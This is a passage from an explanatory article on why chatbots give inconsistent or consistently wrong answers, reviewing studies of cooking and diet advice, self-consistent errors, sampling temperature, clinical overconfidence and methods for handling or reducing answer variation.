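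The woman's case also produced contradictions within single answers. On one of the three days, ChatGPT 4.0, Chatsonic and a chatbot called Pi each advised her to eat both more and less protein. Doctors often recommend more protein for people who are losing muscle and less for people with kidney disease. The chatbots had apparently learned both rules but not how to apply them to someone with both conditions. Conflicting advice about almond flour could cause the same failure, but repeated sampling may put the two halves in different answers, where a reader can't see them together.

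#### Three different limits for sodium

In *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement* (2025), Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues asked GPT-4o, the AI search service Perplexity and Meta's Llama 3 thirty questions about food and heart disease, three times each. They chose these three systems in May 2024. They also tested a version of Llama 3 with retrieval-augmented generation, which looked up passages from the American Heart Association's guidelines and added them to the prompt.

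Three reviewers gave each model a 0 or a 1 for reliability on each question, depending on whether its answers were consistent. They also recorded how often the answers to a question were "partially appropriate", meaning that at least one reviewer judged at least one of the three inappropriate:

| Model | Average reliability (0 to 1) | Questions with partially appropriate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with guidelines | 0.47 | 33% |
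| Perplexity | 0.37 | 37% |
| Llama 3 | 0.26 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 57% |

Plain Llama 3 has the lowest figure in the last column partly because the reviewers rated its answers to another 40% of the questions as simply inappropriate. Adding the guidelines seems to have made Llama 3 more reliable, but the difference between 0.26 and 0.47 wasn't statistically significant. The only statistically significant difference was between Llama 3 with guidelines and GPT-4o.

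The study's main example is the question "How can I reduce sodium in a heart-healthy diet?" Perplexity's three answers included different daily limits:

| Answer | Limit | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 mg | People with heart failure or high blood pressure |
| 2 | Less than 2,000 mg, ideally about 1,500 mg or less | Not stated |
| 3 | Less than 2,300 mg, with an ideal limit of 1,500 mg for people with heart failure | People in general, with a separate target for heart failure |

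Someone with heart failure would find 1,500 mg in all three answers, as a firm limit in the first and an ideal in the other two. A healthy person would find no limit in the first answer, and wouldn't know whether to follow the 2,000 mg in the second or the 2,300 mg in the third. Much of the apparent contradiction between the three numbers arises because the answers apply to different patients. Unstated assumptions can also cause answers about almond flour to differ.

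The reliability scores also count differences that are not contradictions. The researchers say that Llama 3 with guidelines gave varying answers to the same question, because one answer stressed the benefits of eating less sodium, another warned about packaged food and a third explained the health risks. All three can be true, so an average score of 0.47 doesn't mean the model contradicted itself on about half the questions.

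Parameswaran and colleagues also report that some models got worse when asked a question repeatedly, giving an appropriate first answer and an inappropriate second or third. They connect this to drift, a change in a model's behavior over time, for example after an update. But random sampling would also produce some sets of answers that start well and end badly, and about as many that do the reverse. The researchers report only the declines, so their figures can't show a downward trend. Drift is especially unlikely to explain the results for Llama 3, a downloadable model that stays the same unless someone replaces it.

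#### Menus from different months

*ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management* (2025) provides better evidence of real change over time. Ozlu Karahan and Kenger asked ChatGPT-4o for an ordinary menu, a ketogenic (very low in carbohydrate) menu and an intermittent-fasting menu for each of 18 invented people who wanted to lose weight. They entered the same 54 prompts in August, November and December 2024, always in new conversations.

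The ketogenic menus averaged 2,180 kilocalories a day in August and 1,762 in November. The fasting menus fell from 1,811 to 1,397 over the three rounds. The energy in the ordinary menus stayed about the same, but the share from carbohydrate rose from 23% to 31%.

Chance alone could easily change a single menu by more than 400 kilocalories, but an average over 18 people is much steadier because large and small menus balance out. The drop of that size in the average therefore suggests that something about the service had changed, such as the model or its hidden instructions. The study is a poor test of sampling for this reason, but it shows that a person who repeats a question after three months may be asking a different model. The drop was also larger than any difference between the menus for overweight people and those for people with obesity, which did not differ significantly in energy.

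#### The 2026 test

Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, avoided most of these problems by running every repeat within five days in March 2026, each in an empty conversation on a new account. They used the records of six women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal and metabolic disorder. For each woman, they asked the free web versions of four chatbots three times, in Turkish, for a three-day diet plan.

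They calculated the nutrients with dietary software, because the chatbots' own totals were unreliable. For each of the six women, Gemini's first plan claimed at least 1,400 kilocalories a day on average but contained less than 1,200. The researchers then averaged each plan over its three days and compared the repeats using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is roughly the share of all the variation between plans that comes from differences between the women, with the rest coming from differences between repeats for the same woman:

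ICC ≈ variance between women / (variance between women + variance between repeats)

It is 1 if the repeats are identical and near 0 if two plans for the same woman differ as much as plans for different women. Estimates from small samples can even fall below 0. The researchers call values below 0.50 poor, from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and from 0.75 to 0.90 good. They calculated one for energy and one for each of four nutrients:

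| Chatbot, as labeled on its website | Lowest ICC | Highest ICC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.57 (fiber) | 0.83 (protein) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.13 (fat) | 0.45 (energy) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.21 (fiber) | 0.47 (energy) |
| Mistral 2.0 | −0.08 (fat) | 0.48 (protein) |

By this measure, three of the four chatbots had poor reproducibility on everything measured. With only six women, however, the estimates are very uncertain. ChatGPT-4's ICC for energy was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.96, which spans poor to excellent reproducibility. For the other three chatbots, most intervals included zero.

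A low ICC also has two possible causes. Suppose that repeats of the same plan typically vary by 100 kilocalories (as a standard deviation). If a chatbot's plans for different women vary by 300, the ICC is 90,000/100,000, or 0.9. If they vary by only 100, it is 0.5, even though the repeats are just as close together. A chatbot that gave all six women nearly the same diet would therefore score badly even if it repeated itself almost exactly. So the poor scores could mean that the plans changed too much between repeats, too little between women, or both, and either is a problem for someone who wants a personal diet plan.

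Çalık and colleagues measured how much the plans varied, but not how often one plan recommended something another ruled out. Plans can differ in nutrients without contradicting each other, and even those with the same nutrients can contain completely different meals.

The study also repeats the pattern of the GPT-3 test. Two dietitians rated the plans for clinical suitability, but they saw only the first plan from each set of three. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest median score, 92.5 out of 100, although its plans had poor reproducibility on every measure. Its lead over each of the other chatbots wasn't statistically significant. The scores don't show whether the dietitians would have rated its second and third plans as highly, and a patient who asked once could have received any of the three.

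## What agreement between answers says about correctness

Disagreement between answers is much stronger evidence that something is wrong than agreement is that the answers are right. Even so, a patient who received nearly the same diet plan three times would probably trust it more, and so would a cook who asked about almond flour three times and got a yes each time.

If two answers truly contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. (A yes about replacing a quarter of the flour and a no about replacing all of it don't truly contradict each other, because they are about different cakes.) On a yes-or-no question, the split among ten answers therefore limits how many of them can be right:

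| Split of ten answers | Wrong answers if the majority is right | Wrong answers if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 to 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 to 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 10 |

If answers split evenly between two verdicts, half of them are wrong whichever verdict is correct, so a single answer is no more likely to be right than a coin toss. Ten matching answers could all be right or all be wrong, and the answers alone don't show which. When a question has more than two possible answers, several different ones can be wrong. The model's answers about tahini included ½ cup, 1 cup and 1½ cups of sesame seeds for the same half cup of paste, so at least two of those amounts were wrong, and possibly all three.

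In the almond flour case, three of the four printed answers approve the swap, but Mattina, the recipe's author, says it won't work. If she is right, the majority is wrong. A cook who saw all four answers would at least know that the question was in doubt, but one who got only the three approvals would have answers that agreed with one another and contradicted Mattina.

### The teff flour cake

Haduong and colleagues also printed a case in which the answers agree and the cook gets no such warning. A recipe for banana upside-down cake calls for either 1½ cups (210 grams) of all-purpose flour, or 1 cup (140 grams) of all-purpose flour plus 6 tablespoons (55 grams) of teff flour. A reader thought the blogger used only teff and asked whether that would work.

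Someone who appears to be the recipe's author replied on the blog that a cake made only with teff would be dense and probably wouldn't hold together well, because teff is heavy and has no gluten. The baker would need some all-purpose flour, or another flour that gives the same lightness and structure.

The researchers gave the model the question both with and without the recipe, and printed one answer from each version:

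| Prompt | Would all teff work? | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| With the recipe | Yes, it "should work" | The texture may differ slightly from a cake with both flours |
| Without the recipe | Yes, it "can work" | The texture may differ slightly, but the cake should still turn out well |

Teff is optional in the recipe, and the version that includes it has 55 grams of teff in 195 grams of flour, or 28%. Haduong and colleagues call this about a quarter and argue that it suggests, even to someone who knows nothing about teff, that using only teff won't work. The inference isn't certain, because a blogger may list only the variations she has tried. But an answer that took the recipe into account should at least have mentioned that the recipe uses much less teff.

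Two answers from two different prompts can't show what other answers the model would have given. The blog's reply is also a prediction, since nobody reports baking the cake with only teff. But if the reply is right, a cook who compared the two answers would have been falsely reassured. The researchers could identify the mistake because they had a human answer for comparison.

### Why more samples don't expose a repeated error

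All sampled answers to a prompt come from the same model and the same probabilities. If web pages wrongly claim that teff can replace all-purpose flour, as some of Google's results do, a model that learned from them is more likely to write "yes" in each sample. The reader's question may also have pushed the model toward yes, since she thought the blogger had already made the cake that way. These influences affect every answer, so ten samples can't be counted as separate opinions about teff.

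Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, express this mathematically. Suppose someone uses the share of samples that give a certain answer as a measure of confidence in it. The average squared error of that measure has two parts:

error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

Here p is the model's probability of giving the answer, n is the number of samples, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers call p(1 − p)/n the estimation error. It comes from random variation in sampling and shrinks as n grows. They call (p − c)² the model error, which doesn't depend on n.

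In the invented flour question, "yes" has a probability of 0.70. The estimation error is 0.021 with ten samples and 0.00021 with 1,000. If yes is the wrong answer, the model error is 0.49 in both cases. Extra samples give a better estimate of how often the model answers yes, but they contain no information about whether almond flour works, because the model would produce the same mix of answers whether it works or not.

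When a wrong answer is the most probable, drawing more samples makes it more likely to be the most common. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that choosing the most common answer lowered accuracy on 57% of 198 hard science problems for one small model and 66% for another, though it slightly raised their average accuracy.

### How well disagreement predicts errors

Researchers have used questions with known answers to measure how often models are right when their answers agree. One measure of disagreement is semantic entropy, which rises as the answers spread over more meanings.

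In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this method on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. They scored it by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores were very good, from 0.82 to 0.92, but they cover only errors on which the model's answers varied. The method did far worse on errors that the model repeated every time.

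A larger test on newer models included both kinds of error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's 2025 models GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The 53 members of a graduate computer science course who collected the answers each sampled 50 per question at temperature 1. The questions were either graduate-level science with four options or competition mathematics.

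Agreement between answers predicted correctness only weakly. Ding measured the relation with a rank correlation, which is 1 if more agreement always goes with more correct answers and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test.

The science questions show where the weakness lies. In the table, a case is one participant's 50 answers to one question, and it counts as wrong if the most common answer is wrong. The last column is calculated from Ding's averages:

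| Model | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those cases | Wrong among the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | About 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | About 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | About 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | About 65% |

When agreement was low, the most common answer was wrong about two thirds of the time for every model. The error rate at high agreement varied far more between models. With step-by-step reasoning, mini's high-agreement answers were wrong less than half as often as its other answers. For GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, nearly half of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Its answers agreed the most, but its overall accuracy was 48%, slightly below mini's 52%.

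The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the test with fixed versions and 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did, and both models were right on 48% of the questions. An exploratory check of three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence. Some of the agreement on the science questions came from a bias toward certain positions in the list of options, which can't happen with free-text cooking advice.

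Spread was a stronger warning that an answer would be wrong in a forecasting test. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events. They calculated how widely its probability was spread over possible answers before it began to reason, and divided 302 questions into thirds by that spread. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of the questions with the least spread, 39% of those in the middle and 13% of those with the most.

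The news articles supplied with the prompt contained the right answer for only 5% of the questions with the most spread, compared with 16% of those with the least. The model was apparently guessing because it lacked information, and it may do the same when asked about an unfamiliar flour. But even on the questions with the least spread, 44% of its forecasts were wrong.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

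Tan and colleagues call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. This test is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time will repeat it in all 15 samples only about one time in five. At 95%, it will do so slightly less than half the time.

The researchers looked for such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

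A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but repeated sampling misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 10 of each. Repeated sampling could raise suspicion about three quarters of the small model's errors, but only half of the large model's. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current, much larger models.

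On Ding's difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those were wrong, so about 37% of all cases were wrong with high agreement. Ding counts the model as confidently wrong when agreement is at least 80% and no more than 30% of answers are correct. On 28% of the questions, this happened for every participant who tried them. Repeated errors are probably less common on everyday cooking questions, but nobody appears to have measured their rate.

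Tan and colleagues then compared four ways of detecting errors. The scores have the same meaning as before, with 0.5 for guessing, and the ranges cover four models and two sets of questions:

| Method | Errors that varied between samples | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
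| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. A repeated error has almost no entropy, while the answers to some correctly answered questions vary a little, so the method often rates correct answers as more doubtful than errors. The other three methods also did worse, which is more surprising because none of them compares answers. Models seem to process many repeated errors much as they process correct answers.

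Different models can repeat different errors. When Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. So agreement between two models is better evidence of correctness than agreement among one model's answers, but two models can still share a mistake, especially if they learned it from the same websites.

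When models reason before answering, they make fewer errors, but those errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) with reasoning switched on and off, which isolates its effect because the rest of the model stays the same. Each model answered five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, eight times per question, at temperature 0.6.

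Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on one set of mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on graduate-level science questions. The effect remained among questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. But reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

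All wrong answers to a yes-or-no question match, because only one wrong answer is possible. A model that is guessing at a mathematics problem may give ten different numbers, which shows the user that the answers are unreliable. But if a model answers a yes-or-no question about almond flour wrongly all ten times, its answers will agree perfectly, and only a correct answer would break that agreement.

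### Lower temperature and accuracy

Lowering the temperature makes sampled answers agree more, but it makes them more accurate only if the model's most probable answer is right.

In the invented flour question, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.70 to 0.986. The formula from Zhou and colleagues shows what happens to the two kinds of error:

| Temperature | Estimation error with ten samples | Model error if yes is right | Model error if yes is wrong |
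|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.97 |

The lower temperature removes nearly all of the model error if "Yes" is right, but nearly doubles it if "Yes" is wrong. It also makes the mistake harder to notice. A cook who asked twice would get conflicting answers 42% of the time at temperature 1, but less than 3% of the time at 0.2. If "Yes" is wrong, the question would meet the 15-sample criterion for a self-consistent error about 0.5% of the time at temperature 1 and 81% of the time at 0.2.

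Sarfati and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on an eight-billion-parameter version of the forecasting model. They asked it 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, which gave 29,600 answers. The questions typically had short factual answers, such as the name of the court that would hold a certain hearing. For each question, they measured agreement as the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one.

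Average agreement between answers fell steadily from 66% at temperature 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6. It then dropped to 33% at 2.0, where 8% of the outputs were so malformed that software couldn't find an answer in them. The model's stated confidence stayed near 50% throughout.

Average accuracy can stay flat at a lower temperature because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.70 and "No" with probability 0.30 to each of two flour questions, and that yes is right only for the first. The model is right 70% of the time on the first question and 30% on the second, an average of 50%. At temperature 0.2, it is right 98.6% of the time on the first and 1.4% on the second. The average is still 50%, but a cook who asks the second question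 now gets bad advice almost every time.

Agreement between answers can separate easy questions from hard ones, but it can't show which temperature is best. At any one temperature, scattered answers suggest that the model lacks the knowledge to answer consistently. Lowering the temperature makes the answers agree more without adding any knowledge, so wrong answers become harder to detect from scatter.

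An AI agent carried out the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results. The experiments covered only one small model and a subject in which it was usually wrong. On questions where a model's most probable answer is nearly always right, a low temperature should improve accuracy by preventing occasional wrong samples. Very high temperatures clearly make answers worse. Outside these two cases, the results give no reason to expect a lower temperature to correct wrong advice.

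### Dangerous answers with high agreement

Repeated errors matter most when someone could get hurt. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A wrong answer counted as a high-risk error if a radiologist had judged that a doctor acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement.

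The researchers also sampled repeated answers and used their entropy to calculate a confidence score. The score is 1 if every answer is the same option and falls as the answers spread out across options. The researchers call an answer dangerously overconfident if it is wrong, clinically risky and has a score of at least 0.80.

In one experiment, they compared a single greedy answer with the most common of up to 20 sampled answers. It covered eight models, two of which gave only three or five answers per question because they were so large or slow to run. These are the averages when the models had no reference material:

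| Outcome | Single greedy answer | Most common sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| High-risk error | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Dangerously overconfident | Not defined for one answer | 6.9% |

The 6.9% is about 14 of the 200 questions for each model. It also means that roughly three quarters of the high-risk errors had high agreement, so a doctor who accepted only consistent answers would still have accepted most of those errors.

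The results for all 34 models were similar. Their confidence scores averaged 94.9 out of 100 for correct answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. A gap this small makes it hard to choose a cutoff that catches the high-risk errors without rejecting many correct answers. On the question the models did worst on, all 34 were wrong, and 33 chose a high-risk option.

These figures also give little evidence that lower temperatures are safer. Greedy decoding, the extreme case of a low temperature, produced about as many high-risk errors as choosing the most common sampled answer. The average confidence score in that experiment was already 96.7, so a lower temperature had little variation left to remove.

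Better information had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a short explanation by a clinician to each prompt, average accuracy across the 34 models rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and dangerous overconfidence fell from 8.0% to 1.6%. These gains are a best case, because the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations. The high-risk errors that remained still had an average confidence score of 85.4.

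## What to do with several answers

A cook who gets several conflicting answers can use the most common one, merge them, examine the disagreement, find a missing fact, consult a source, or leave the question unanswered. The designer of a chatbot that samples several answers before replying has the same options.

### Returning the majority answer

The simplest procedure is to extract the verdict from each answer and return the most common one. Three of the four printed answers about almond flour are yes and one is no, so a vote returns yes, a verdict that Mattina, the recipe's author, rejects. Voting also discards answer 1's suggestion of a gluten-free blend, which she recommends too.

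Voting helps when each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If each answer is independently 70% likely to be right, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of nine 90% of the time. If each is only 30% likely to be right, those figures fall to 22% and 10%. A user can't tell from the votes which case applies, and voting can't correct an error that the model repeats every time.

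Voting also works only if some of the answers match. The four amounts of sesame seeds the model suggested for tahini were all different, so none had a majority. Samanta and colleagues ran into the same problem when three copies of a two-billion-parameter model discussed math word problems. On 45.6% of the problems, no two copies gave the same answer, so a random tie-break decided the consensus answer.

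### Merging the answers

To merge several answers, software takes each claim, counts how many of the other answers support it, and writes a new answer from the best-supported claims. *Improving LLM Generations via Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement* (2024) reports that such a method reduces invented facts more than choosing one whole response does, and that it made generated biographies more accurate.

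Keeping only the claims that at least half of the cake answers support gives something like "Yes, almond flour works, and keep the almond extract." The advice to add flour and the advice to add milk are both removed, since only one answer supports each. This eliminates a contradiction, but the merged answer is worded more confidently than most of the originals and, if Mattina is right, its verdict is still wrong. Keeping every claim would result in advice to add both flour and milk.

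Lists of possible causes are easier to merge, because several can be true. Haduong and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the merging method to suit the type of question. But a long list can still be a poor answer. They give the example of a baker whose madeleines were dry within a few hours. GPT-3 replied with four tips, including to bake "the blondies" long enough, which names the wrong cake and is unlikely to fix dryness. The researchers warn that a badly presented set of answers can confuse a user and make the dish more likely to fail, even if every answer is correct.

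### Showing the disagreement

A chatbot could also show the user the conflict. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that shows the model's main answer and lets the user check each claim against other samples that support or contradict it. A cook who got answer 4 about the cake could see that answer 1 contradicts it on the swap and answer 2 contradicts it on the batter.

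Whether this helps depends on how people respond to conflicting answers. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. ChatGPT wrote the passages, and the researchers edited them so that some named the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and others named Germany. The participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

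Seeing inconsistent passages lowered people's trust in the AI by about 0.16 standard deviations, after adjustment for the share of correct passages and other differences. The evidence that it improved understanding is weaker. Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, and a gain of 0.13 standard deviations appeared only after the adjustment. In separate analyses, the gain appeared among people who read two passages but not among those who read three. Scores also rose with the share of correct passages, so they partly measure whether people learned the right facts.

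The most useful figures cover people whose own first guess differed from the answer that most of their passages gave. Adding up the published groups gives this:

| Passages | Switched to the correct answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A single dissenting passage made people more cautious, but it discouraged them from choosing the right answer about as much as the wrong one. The groups were small, so these results are rough. Many participants with three passages apparently went with the majority, and one was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Showing a cook "three of four answers say yes" could easily lead them to do the same.

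Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two answers when it is less accurate. That advice is based on a single trivia question and on simulations of models with varying accuracy, so 90% is best treated as a rough threshold.

Later work suggests that how the answers are displayed matters a great deal. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions of images. Their system asked three models for three descriptions each and condensed all nine into two forms, a summary of agreements and disagreements and a single description with the alternatives written in, such as "the chair is red, pink, or magenta". With these, participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with one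 description that showed no alternatives. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable, and 14 of the 15 preferred seeing the variations.

These participants couldn't check the descriptions against the image, just as a cook can't check an answer against a cake she hasn't baked yet. The summary may also have spared them from comparing long texts, which Lee and colleagues suspect was the problem with showing three passages. But the nine descriptions came from three models, so the result doesn't show how much users would gain from repeated answers by one model.

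*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain list of outputs with a graph that merges shared wording and branches where the texts differ. Across three online studies with 40 to 47 participants each, the graph was better for judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied, while the list was better for finding specific differences. The cook needs the specific differences for her cake, so a summary such as "the answers differ on whether almond flour can hold the cake together" would probably help her more than either a graph or a vote count.

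### Asking for the missing fact

Sampled answers can also help a chatbot decide what to ask the user. If some answers apply to replacing part of an ingredient and others to replacing all of it, the chatbot can ask which the cook means and then answer only for that case.

For the cranberry cake, a good question would be "Do you want to replace all the flour or only some of it?" Her reply would determine the verdict. This question is more useful than ten more samples, because only she knows how much flour she wants to replace. If she wants to replace all of it, the chatbot could ask whether she is avoiding gluten before it suggests a blend. For the tahini, the chatbot could have asked what "2-4 oil" meant instead of guessing tablespoons.

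A clarifying question doesn't help when the user has already supplied the fact or doesn't know it. The reader with the banana cake had said she wanted to use only teff flour, and the model still got it wrong, so the problem was the model's knowledge or its use of the recipe. The baker whose bread stalled couldn't have said whether the yeast had been active. A cook who has to answer five questions before getting an answer about flour may well give up, so the chatbot should ask only for facts that would change its answer.

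### Consulting a source

A chatbot with access to the web can look for a page that settles the question, base its answer on that page and link to it. For the cake, the obvious source is the recipe's comment section, where Mattina answered no. But a reader there successfully replaced about a third of the flour, so the chatbot would need to report the amount along with the result.

Links to sources can help people judge an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. When its responses had clickable sources, people relied more on the correct ones and less on the incorrect ones. Conflicting passages had a worse effect in Lee and colleagues' study, where they reduced acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers. The Theta study also found that people relied less on wrong answers when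 the explanation contradicted itself, though this conflict was within one answer, not between samples.

A source only helps if it exists and is right. GPT-3 invented links to tahini recipes, and some real web pages wrongly recommend teff in place of all-purpose flour. A chatbot that retrieved one of those pages would repeat the bad advice and cite the page.

### Declining to answer

A designer can also set a minimum level of agreement and have the chatbot decline to answer whenever its sampled answers fall below it. With three out of four answers (75%) agreeing on yes, the chatbot would decline the almond flour question at a threshold of 80% but answer yes at 70%.

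Haduong and colleagues propose that a model should decline when its confidence is low relative to the skill needed to answer the question. But the user then gets nothing, even when useful advice exists. In this case the chatbot could decline to predict how almond flour would behave and still suggest the gluten-free blend. Agreement among answers is also a poor safety check, as the radiology test showed.

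### Matching the response to the risk

Haduong and colleagues argue that no single response suits every question. They want designers to consider the risk of harm to people or their surroundings, the risk that the task will fail, and the skill the user needs. Heart surgery involves great risk and skill, while laundry is unlikely to hurt anyone but requires experience for some fabrics. Skill matters because novices are less likely to notice a bad answer and because some tasks leave little room for error. Tempering dark chocolate means holding it between 86 and 90°F, so a vague answer can ruin it, whereas a stew may be fine after anywhere from five to eight hours.

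If a chatbot wrongly says that almond flour will work in a recipe, the cook wastes some ingredients and an afternoon, and she finds out that the answer was wrong. The chatbot can reasonably give its best guess, mention that its answers disagreed and let her decide whether to risk it. It should be more careful with a beginner baking for a wedding, because she is less able to rescue the batter and has more to lose if it fails.

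Suppose a cook asks whether a substitute is safe for a guest with a nut allergy. A wrong yes could put the guest in the hospital or worse, and having the guest taste the food first would carry the same risk. Haduong and colleagues say that a system should not answer questions like this, including requests for substitutes because of dietary restrictions, unless it can retrieve sources. Majority voting is especially unsuitable here, because even if nine answers say the substitute is safe and only one says it contains nuts, the sensible response is to check the label.

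Hedging appeared in 79% of the top-rated answers in the GPT-3 study, so an honest "should work" about a cake needn't put users off. But "should be safe" doesn't help someone with an allergy, because it means the answer may be wrong and doesn't give them a way to check.

The researchers turned these considerations into a questionnaire for designers. Its questions include when the system should decline and how it should combine several answers. They also sketch a second version of their recipe system, which they did not build or test. It would estimate how much skill each recipe needs, show several answers with sources and levels of uncertainty, and filter out bad links.

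### Making the answers more alike

The options so far are ways to handle answers that vary. Developers can also try to make a model's answers vary less, and two recent methods do this in very different ways.

de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, link the random draws behind different answers. Their method starts from another way to sample a token. The software adds a random number gᵢ to the logarithm of each token's probability pᵢ and picks the token with the highest total:

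chosen token = the i with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this picks every token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. The software normally uses new random numbers for each answer, but the researchers reuse the same ones, with an adjustment that carries them from one position in the text to the next without changing the model's probabilities.

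Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 under one wording of the flour question and 0.60 under another. The two answers begin with the same word 54% of the time with separate draws and 90% of the time with shared draws. Over many sets of random numbers, "Yes" still comes up 70% of the time for the first wording and 60% for the second.

The researchers tested the method on 300 questions and a paraphrase of each, at temperature 1, using four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Another model scored how similar in meaning the two answers were. In the last column, the researchers also combined the probabilities from several paraphrases, which does change them:

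| Model | Separate draws | Shared draws | Shared draws and combined paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| Mistral | 72.0 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3, basic version | 71.2 | 80.1 | 82.0 |

Shared draws alone raised the scores by only about two points for the two models trained to follow instructions, which are the most like a chatbot. The scores measure similarity rather than correctness, and two answers can be similar in most respects but reach opposite verdicts.

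Samanta and colleagues have three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. They then train the model to favor the reasoning behind the majority's final answer over the reasoning of the minority, so nobody has to supply the correct answers.

On math problems, this made small models more consistent and more accurate. The share of samples that matched the most common answer rose by up to 27.6 percentage points. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the accuracy of single answers rose from 58% to 77% on school-level word problems and from 23% to 46% on a harder set. Some of the improvement came from models learning to finish within a short length limit, but gains reportedly remained without it.

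Training toward a majority can also lower accuracy. In the same paper, a method that rewarded the majority of separate answers, without any discussion, lowered it on the word problems by 22 points for one Llama model and 14 for another. A second method without discussion improved both models, so the effect also depends on other details of the training. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a fairly competent model and may amplify that model's biases. If the cake's three-to-one split were typical, the training would push the model further toward yes.

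The main objection to both methods is that uniform answers can hide the model's uncertainty from the user. If the random numbers are fixed, the same prompt always gets the same answer, as de Mijolla and colleagues point out. A cook who asked about almond flour four times would get the same verdict each time, with no sign that the model had nearly given the opposite one. She might well take the repetition as reassurance. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work in which people were largely sensitive to whether a model's responses were consistent, but less so to whether they were correct.

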